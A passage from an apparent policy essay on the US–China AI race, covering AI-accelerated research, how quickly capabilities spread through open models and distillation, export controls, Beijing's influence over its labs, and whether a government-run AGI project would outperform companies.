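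Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on how much compute its developer uses and how efficiently the developer uses it. Researchers improve only the efficiency, so to double overall progress they must find improvements perhaps two to three times as fast.
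2. Finding improvements takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute stays the same, the work must increase by the square of the desired speedup, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. After months of faster progress, keeping up the pace might therefore take about ten times the original amount of work.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold increase, close to this result. The same reasoning suggests that it would be hard to keep accelerating. In the last quarter of the lead-time example, the leader works at eight times its original speed. If it reached that speed only by finding improvements faster, with a fixed supply of compute for experiments, it would need 64 times the original amount of research work, and more as easy ideas ran out.

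Better AI might supply that work, since a lab can run many copies of it. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The main uncertainty is whether each generation of AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder. The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Faster progress in those areas would still help a lab build its next model, but would help less with choosing research directions or planning a war.

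### How quickly capabilities spread

A lead also depends on how easily others can follow. One way to measure this is the price of using AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost falls about 13-fold a year, so work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 a year from now. It falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

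Cheaper AI does not by itself make other states independent of the leader. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. OpenAI made both models, so a foreign government that benefited from the lower price still needed an American supplier. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that frontier models are becoming cheaper to run as well as smarter. A leader can use the savings to run more copies of its own AI. The per-question prices leave out the cost of training a leading model, which remains very high.

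Open-weight models are better evidence of spread, because anyone with enough computers can run one without its developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days these models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about 4.4 months using METR's data, and cites an average of about four months on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

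The delay is longer in hacking, which matters more for security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch AI analysis, finds that the leading open model scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it to do well on them, but the open models are also useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent ones can do many of the tasks, including coding, that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

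These comparisons probably understate the leaders' advantage, because frontier labs have stronger models that they have not released. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the real delay is seven months. A delay of a given length matters more as progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months lets them handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, the same lead lets them handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

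Followers can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them, which saves much of the trial and error. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a government project could block it by keeping its best model secret. The project would then have to replace the sales revenue that now pays for much of the next model's development.

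Stealing the weights would help a follower more. In the example of the accelerating leader, a theft after nine months would cut the gap from 18 months to zero. The thief would still need chips to run the model and might not know how to build a better one, so a leader with more compute could pull ahead again. Stolen know-how can reduce the leader's remaining advantage. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for China's benefit.

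The evidence therefore suggests that a lead would be short, at least for the kinds of AI that companies sell. The evidence is weaker for a secret model that does its own research, because nobody has yet had to catch up with one.

### From better AI to power over other states

A state with much better AI might still be unable to make others obey it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, they point out, losing would be much less frightening, because the losers could resist together and might catch up.

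The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, but this monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The American stockpile was small at first, and bombing Soviet cities might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

Superintelligence might be more useful for coercion if it could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. But designing a new weapon takes less time than equipping an army with it, so a rival with weaker AI can catch up if its factories are faster. Suppose the leader's AI designs a drone system that could disable the rival's weapons, and the leader needs 18 months to build enough drones. A rival that gets the same design six months later but can build the drones in 12 months finishes at the same time. If the rival also needs 18 months,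 the leader has six months in which to act.

A lead of a few months would be easier to exploit in software attacks, because they need no factories. The leading state could break into networks before its rivals found the same flaws. But the victims could disconnect important systems, and a nuclear-armed state might treat an attack on its missile controls as the start of a war. To dominate such a state, the leader would need an attack that worked almost completely the first time, since one that disabled 95% of 200 missiles would still leave ten.

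A lead could still give a state a great deal of influence, even if the state could not dominate others. The state could sell its best models to friendly countries, deny them to others, or attach conditions. Countries that rely on these models for their banks and hospitals might give in to demands that a nuclear-armed state would refuse.

### Does the inventor or the adopter gain more?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that governments focus too much on who invents a technology first. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, raise productivity across many industries, but usually only after decades, because firms have to reorganise their work around them. In Ding's account, the state that spreads the technology most widely gains the most economic power. To do that, it needs many ordinary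 engineers who can adapt the technology more than a few brilliant inventors.

One of his cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. American manufacturers made wide use of machine tools, which produce interchangeable metal parts. Their use spread from making guns to making sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and common technical standards made it easier to move a method from one factory to another. Germany had also seemed well placed to overtake Britain, since its universities led in chemistry and its companies came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes, but dyes affected only a few industries.

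A country that uses AI widely could overtake the country that invented it. Suppose the inventor's AI makes the work it is used for 30% more productive, but firms use it for only a tenth of the economy's work. The country gains about 3%. A second country has older AI that raises productivity by 20%, but uses it for 40% of its work and gains about 8%. On this view, a government should spend more on training, technical standards and help for small firms, and worry less about a few months' lead. Moving the best researchers to a secret site could slow the spread of AI at home.

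Ding's theory may not apply to AI that can do research itself. Unlike an electric motor, such an AI could design its successor, so it could increase the lead of the lab that built it before anyone else adopted it. It might also speed up adoption by doing the work of engineers whom firms would otherwise have to train.

Even so, factories, laws and habits would take time to change, and many firms would wait to see whether they could trust the AI with their work. Ding explains which economies grow strongest over decades, whereas Aschenbrenner fears a military shock within months. Both could be right, because the first state to build superintelligence might have a brief and dangerous advantage in hacking, and a country that adopted AI more widely might still end up richer.

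### States that cannot be first

Countries outside the United States and China have little chance of building the most capable AI first, so the speed at which AI spreads matters more to them. If they can get almost the same capabilities a few months later, they do not need to build them first. Their main options for getting AI differ in how far behind each would leave them and in who could cut off their supply.

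| Option | Delay behind the best public models | Who could cut off the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access to a closed model | None, while the supplier cooperates | The company or its government |
| Share computing facilities with partners | Depends on what the partners train | A partner or a chip supplier |
| Run an open-weight model at home | About three to seven months | Nobody, once the country has the weights |
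| Train a domestic model | Usually longer | Chip suppliers, for future models |

Buying foreign AI is the fastest option. In 2025, Estonia began AI Leap, a national programme to give about 20,000 secondary school students access to AI tools, starting with a version of ChatGPT. A country of 1.3 million people could hardly have built an equivalent in time. If the supplier raised its prices or withdrew, schools could change products without much harm. A power grid or an army that relied on one foreign model would have a much more serious problem, as the brief American restriction on Claude Fable 5 suggested.

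Partnerships let states share the cost of developing AI. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These would let European developers train large models at home, but developers would still need researchers and customers to produce a leading model, and American companies would probably design most of the chips. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a looser partnership with Japan, South Korea and other countries to coordinate supplies of chips, minerals and other goods that AI needs. Members gain influence over those supply chains but no right to use American models.

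South Korea has one of the most ambitious domestic programmes. In August 2025, its government chose five teams to compete for public money and computing power, aiming for models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. It planned to drop teams in stages, and in January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver's team, partly for using a component with weights from a Chinese model. Insisting on full independence can slow a programme down, because reusing foreign work is often the quickest way to catch up.

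Switzerland has a more modest goal than building the most capable AI. According to Mozilla, a public consortium there used public supercomputers to train a national model and released its weights, data and training code. Researchers can examine how the model works, and the government can run it without a foreign company's permission, even if it is less capable than the leading models. Small projects can also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a phone model that helps East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants.

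For most countries, open models weaken the argument for training a general model from scratch. Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of losing access to foreign AI, which would cost it $10 billion. Complete protection would be worth about $500 million a year. If the country could avoid 90% of the loss by running an open model on its own computers, a domestic model would add protection worth only about $50 million a year. A domestic model might still be worth building to train local experts or support a neglected language.

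This reasoning depends on companies continuing to publish strong open models. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them by choice or on Beijing's orders. A country would keep the models it already had, but these would soon be out of date and a poor defence against hackers who can use newer ones. A government therefore has reason to negotiate early access to the best closed models for the people who protect its power stations and hospitals, even if it runs open models for most other work.

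If AI research accelerates as in the lead-time example, none of these options might be enough to make up a six-month delay. Outsiders would then need influence over the leading project or an agreement that limits it. They would have to bargain early, while the project still needed their chips, machines or electricity.

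## How close China is, and how it would respond to an American project

An American project to beat China makes sense only if China is close behind and trying to reach the same goal. Researchers have tested Chinese models many times and measured Chinese computing power fairly well, but they know much less about what the Chinese government intends.

### The gap in models

In early December 2026, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index of general ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. In the essay *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) asks why American models have pulled ahead again.

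The gap was only three points in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57. But the company revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. The Kimi model that now ranks twelfth ranked fourth on the old version, so much of the change came from the test. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it measures long, difficult work. If so, Chinese models were already further behind in July than they seemed.

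Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%. These percentages depend on how the test awards points, so models with similar scores can still differ greatly in what they can do.

The gap between Chinese and American models is easier to interpret in months. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese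 models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

The result still depends on the test. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Fable 5, the first American model to beat Kimi K3's July score, came out 37 days before Kimi K3. By that count, China was about five weeks behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up. Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that China was six months behind, partly because he expected the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

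Government tests of hacking ability also showed a substantial gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Given 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

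Chinese models have since become better at hacking. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. The committees conclude that China is no longer safely six months behind, though their example still implies a gap of about five months. Z.ai's model may be harder to keep from criminals than Mythos Preview, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

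Released Chinese models are therefore probably four to eight months behind American ones overall. The gap between the two countries' unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

### Computing power and export controls

China is much further behind in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so they can use somewhat more compute than these figures show.

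China is closer to the United States than its sevenfold shortage of compute would suggest. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would need about 21 months to match its rival's current abilities without more compute. Chinese labs have done better than this, partly by designing efficient models and partly by learning from American ones. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, which does not directly improve their next model.

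American export controls largely caused the shortage. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes their expansion in *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), a Guancha interview about China's difficulties in the AI competition. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. In 2022, the Biden administration restricted advanced chips and the machines that make them, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data fast enough to keep them running.

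The supply of memory now limits production at Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. By then, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it about 99 times as much compute overall.

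Smuggling has weakened the controls. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips could explain why China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

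Opponents argue that the controls encourage China to replace American technology. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from inside Huawei that Chinese firms have largely overcome the restrictions. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Cai expects that further pressure will make Chinese companies stop chasing closed American models and compete through open ones that developers everywhere can use.

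Supporters reply that Chinese chips are still a poor substitute for Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds the Chinese chips' software unstable and badly documented, so developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

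Export controls have clearly reduced China's supply of chips. Their effect on its best models is less clear, since nobody knows what Chinese labs would have built with more compute. The shortage may matter more from now on, because a lab that uses AI to do its research needs chips for every copy of the AI it runs.

### How Beijing steers its labs

Communist Party rules call for a party branch in any company with at least three party members. A branch gives officials a regular way to tell the company what they want, though it does not usually run the business.

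Registration gives them more formal power. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under guidance from 2024, the company checks the model's answers to at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate list of forbidden questions. These rules do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

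Chips are scarce, so the Chinese government can also influence what companies build by deciding who gets them. A lab that follows official priorities can expect both chips and customers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes East Data, West Computing, a programme that aimed to raise national capacity to 300 quintillion calculations a second in 2025. The Cairo Review reports that the government is also pressing large state-owned companies to invest in compute and support open-source AI. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing of compute, testing of models and a national system to monitor computing capacity and direct its use.

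Through the AI Plus programme, Chinese officials are prioritising the use of AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials judge local governments partly by such targets.

Even without a takeover, government steering leaves a lab less time for research that might fail, because the lab has to report to officials and work on their projects. The Cairo Review considers this gradual loss of initiative the main danger for China, while the United States is more likely to leave companies alone until a crisis and then intervene in a hurry.

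### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

China's official plans mostly describe a race to use AI widely. Its 2017 strategy aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its AI Plus plan sets no date for AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so the same sentence can sound like a plan for AGI or for better software, depending on the translation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on kinds of progress other than AGI.

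China's open models are also evidence that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence. A government that expected AI to win wars would probably not let companies release their best models for anyone to use. The House committees suggest that Beijing allows this to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They also cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would remove this evidence against a race.

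Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Such statements help attract investors and researchers, so they may exaggerate what the companies expect.

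eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations by January 2026. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was less than a 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years. Money is one obstacle. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

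Chinese military writers discuss "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps control drones, find targets and speed up commanders' decisions. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, says China's leading models can support intelligence analysis and planning. High energy use and slow responses have kept the armed forces from using them widely. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, though the House report has an annex on Z.ai and the army's Cyberspace Force. Chinese scholars of military AI discuss superintelligence, but as a long-term risk.

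Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government helps them, but there is little public evidence that the government has a programme to build superintelligence first. A secret programme could exist, though it would have to compete with AI Plus for a small supply of chips.

### How each government reads the other

A security dilemma arises when one state's attempts to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI often meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a spy break into one. According to the Cairo Review, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos to look for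 weaknesses in Chinese networks.

| Government action | Reason given at home | How the other government may read it |
|---|---|---|
| US testing of models before release | To find dangers early | Spies get first use of new capabilities |
| US contracts for classified AI work | To give the armed forces good tools | The labs belong to the military |
| US export controls | To slow China's military | To hold back China's whole economy |
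| Chinese party branches and registration | To keep public order | The labs are already state-owned in practice |
| Chinese support for open models | To spread the use of AI | To make other countries dependent |

Chinese analysts cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Anthropic engineers' work inside the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles limit the state. They can also point to Biden's use of a Korean War defence law to collect safety reports and to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board. American officials may have seen the restriction on Claude Fable 5 as a safety measure, but to Beijing it could also look like the government taking charge of a weapon.

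American safety concerns can also sound like an excuse for containment. Huxiu's Chinese editors introduce the American report by saying that it describes security threats ultimately to lobby for the suppression of China. Cai says that three US administrations have agreed that China is America's main strategic competitor in AI.

Washington is similarly suspicious of Chinese policy. The House committees compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei. That equipment spread through American phone networks because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to help remove it. The committees write that Chinese AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Subsidies and state shareholders give them some reason to think so. But Chinese companies would also have a commercial reason to publish their models, since publishing attracts foreign customers who might not trust or pay for a closed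 Chinese service.

### What China might do about an American project

A merger of the American labs under government command would strengthen the case in Beijing for tighter control. The Cairo Review argues that China would consider harsher measures if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies that did not share the state's priorities. China would probably begin by requiring government access to models, directing chips to chosen labs, and limiting foreign use. It would formally nationalise the companies only if those measures failed.

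China could not match the computing power of a large American project. A project that used one-seventh of American AI compute would have about as much as the whole of China. Beijing would therefore have strong reasons to steal the project's models, sabotage it or negotiate limits on it. China also has more to lose than America from a conflict that stopped chip production in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as America's. That makes an attack on Taiwan's chip factories less attractive, though a government that feared permanent domination might attack anyway.

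### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics of race rhetoric argue that it can bring about the competition it describes. The head of an American lab may compare AI to nuclear weapons to encourage caution, but Chinese officials who believe the labs and the US government are already working together may take the comparison as a statement of American policy. They would then have a reason to bring their own labs closer to the state, and Washington could cite this as proof that it was right about the race.

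A rough calculation shows when an American project would be worth this danger. Suppose China has a 20% chance of starting an all-out project if the United States does not, and a 70% chance if it does. Suppose too that an American project would cut the chance of losing such a race from 50% to 10%. The overall chance of losing to China would then fall from 10% to 7%. But if every race had a 10% chance of ending in a disaster for both countries, the overall chance of such a disaster would rise from 2% to 7%. Under these assumptions, the project would make the United States less safe unless losing was considerably worse than a shared disaster.

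American rhetoric cannot fully explain China's development of AI, because China published its national AI strategy in 2017, years before American officials talked seriously about AGI. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to build better models.

Supporters of an American project reply that waiting for proof of a Chinese one could be fatal. If China is six months behind and a secret project lets it work at twice the American pace, it will catch up in six months, or in a year at one and a half times the pace. Before then, American intelligence would have to find the project and convince the president, and the government would have to respond.

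This is a good argument for preparing early, but it does not show that the government must take over the labs. Private American labs would continue their research while officials looked for evidence. The government could meanwhile improve security, plan how it would share compute in an emergency and ask Congress for the powers it would need. These steps would alarm Beijing less than a project whose stated purpose was military dominance.

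### Three misjudged rivals

The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb. The fear was reasonable in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg captured German scientists' papers that clearly showed how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterward because its original purpose no longer existed. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

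American officials also overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missiles. After the Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about his production lines. In early 1960, US intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was probably four. President John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on closing the gap, still expanded the American missile force, and the Soviets later built up their own.

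American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949, analysts put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviets tested their bomb the next month, on 29 August. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs had given them details of the American design, which saved them much of the trial and error. Many Americans had assumed that a poorer and recently devastated country would need much longer.

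American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind in AI until the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline overstated China's progress, as later hacking tests and a revised index showed.

During the Second World War, American officials knew that Germany had capable scientists and wrongly assumed that it had a large bomb programme. In 1949, they knew that the Soviet Union had a bomb programme but underestimated its speed. American knowledge of China today is closer to the German case, because China has skilled labs and ambitious companies but no known national project to build superintelligence. Theft could still make China faster than its compute suggests, just as it sped up the Soviet bomb programme.

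### Signs of a real race

A secret project would need many chips, a lot of electricity and some of China's best researchers, and all three could leave traces. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

| Possible sign | Why a secret project might cause it | Another explanation |
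|---|---|---|
| Chips move from commercial clouds to one guarded site | The state is pooling compute | A company is training a large product |
| Leading researchers stop publishing and travelling | They have joined secret work | Their employer is protecting trade secrets |
| The best models no longer appear as open weights | The state wants to keep them | Companies want more revenue |
| Labs turn customers away despite strong demand | Research has priority over sales | Export controls have caused a shortage |

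No single sign would prove that a secret project exists. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance of such a project, and each sign is four times as likely to appear if the project exists. One sign would raise the chance to about 31%, and two independent signs would raise it to 64%. But the signs may not be independent, because they could share another cause. A severe chip shortage, for example, could make companies both pool their compute and turn customers away without any plan to build superintelligence.

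*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that an American project include a body to track rivals' AI progress and plan for a foreign AGI or the theft of the project's model weights. Such a body would be even more useful before the government decided to start a project. It would need to be independent of the project's managers, who would have an interest in finding a dangerous rival.

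ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without knowing who rents chips, and suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. That would work for American companies' clouds, including those abroad, but not for Huawei chips in Chinese data centres. As export controls push Chinese labs towards domestic hardware, the United States may find it harder to monitor them.

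## Would governments develop AI more competently than companies?

A US government project would help only if officials could develop AI faster, guard it better or make it safer than supervised companies would. Even proof of a secret Chinese project would therefore not show that the United States should start its own.

### Two successes and two disappointments

Supporters of a national AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Governments also ran large AI programmes in the 1980s, with less success. The costs below are not adjusted for inflation.

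| Programme | Dates | Cost | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 1942–1946 | About $2 billion | An atomic bomb | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo (US) | 1961–1972 | About $25 billion | A person on the Moon before 1970 | First landing in July 1969 |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | About $400 million | Computers that reason | Working prototypes with few buyers |
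| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | Some useful technology, but nothing close to the original goal |

A central project can try many approaches if it has enough money. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them building or running factories. Nobody knew which method of making bomb fuel would work best, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for several at once. Three plants in Tennessee each enriched uranium in a different way, while reactors in Washington State made plutonium.

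Private companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. DuPont designed and built the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and about 20,000 companies and universities contributed to Apollo. The US government chose the goals, paid for the work and coordinated it.

Japan's trade ministry organised its AI programme in a similar way. Eight electronics companies lent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo, which designed computers that used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. The machines worked, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. In 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

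The Japanese plan alarmed American officials. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. In 1985, the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. DARPA cut back its AI research later in the decade, when progress fell short of its promises, though the research contributed to software used to plan military transport in the 1991 Gulf War.

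Private companies did not build thinking machines in the 1980s either, because the science was not ready. American firms that sold specialized computers for AI lost most of their market around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Those firms had to change course or close, whereas the Japanese institute kept broadly to its plan for the full ten years.

DARPA later made much faster progress on self-driving vehicles by offering a prize. In 2004, it promised $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed a desert course fastest, and the best vehicle covered less than eight miles. It doubled the prize the next year, and five vehicles finished a course of about 132 miles. DARPA only had to define success and let the teams work out how to achieve it.

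### How AI differs from bombs and Moon rockets

Apollo's managers knew exactly what would count as success, but AGI has no agreed definition. Even the congressional commission that proposed an AI Manhattan Project set two thresholds for AGI. A government could choose a clearer goal, such as AI that repairs power-grid software as well as the best engineers do, but it might not need the world's most capable model to achieve that goal.

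The atomic bomb and the Moon rocket each had one customer, the government that ordered them. AI labs have millions of customers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, explains that labs use customers' feedback and mistakes to train their next models. A secret project would lose most of this information.

By the end of 1942, physicists had produced a nuclear chain reaction, so they knew the basic science was sound. AI developers know that more compute generally produces better models, but they often cannot predict or explain the results of particular experiments. jhallard attributes much of a lab's success to luck and to decisions made under great time pressure.

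Wartime physicists also had few other places to do important research, and many thought working on the bomb was their duty. By contrast, AI researchers can easily move to a rival lab, because California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors.

Building power stations and data centres is much more like the Manhattan Project than AI research is, since engineers know what to build and how. The government could therefore speed up AI development by helping with construction, while leaving the research to companies.

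### What governments and labs spend

The Genesis Mission is the closest the United States has to a national AI project. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Its researchers apply AI to problems such as chronic disease, the power grid and the design of nuclear weapon components. As of July 2026, the federal government had committed more than $5 billion to the mission (White House, 2026, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*).

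Most of the projects are small. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the largest of the first 278 awards was $60 million over three years, for work on AI and nuclear energy. If the 278 awards totaled $293 million, the others averaged about $840,000. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) reports 297 projects by October.

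The Genesis Mission also depends on the companies that a national project might replace. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies have promised AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI.

Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, about 100 times the federal commitment to Genesis. Genesis is not meant to build the most capable model, so this comparison shows how little the government has spent so far, but not how well it would do if it tried to build one.

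The government could spend much more. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US GDP a year, which would be roughly $125 billion today. Anthropic's computing agreements come to about $100 billion a year if they run for an average of five years. Spending on Apollo's scale could therefore pay for one leading lab's computing, but probably not for all the labs'.

Congress would also have to keep paying. The president's 2027 budget request would have moved $1.2 billion from the Department of Energy's science office to its AI and quantum office, but a House spending bill gave the AI office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has had to deny reports that he is diverting other research money to it. Companies can also lose funding if investors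 lose confidence in them, but they can look for other investors.

### Would the researchers stay?

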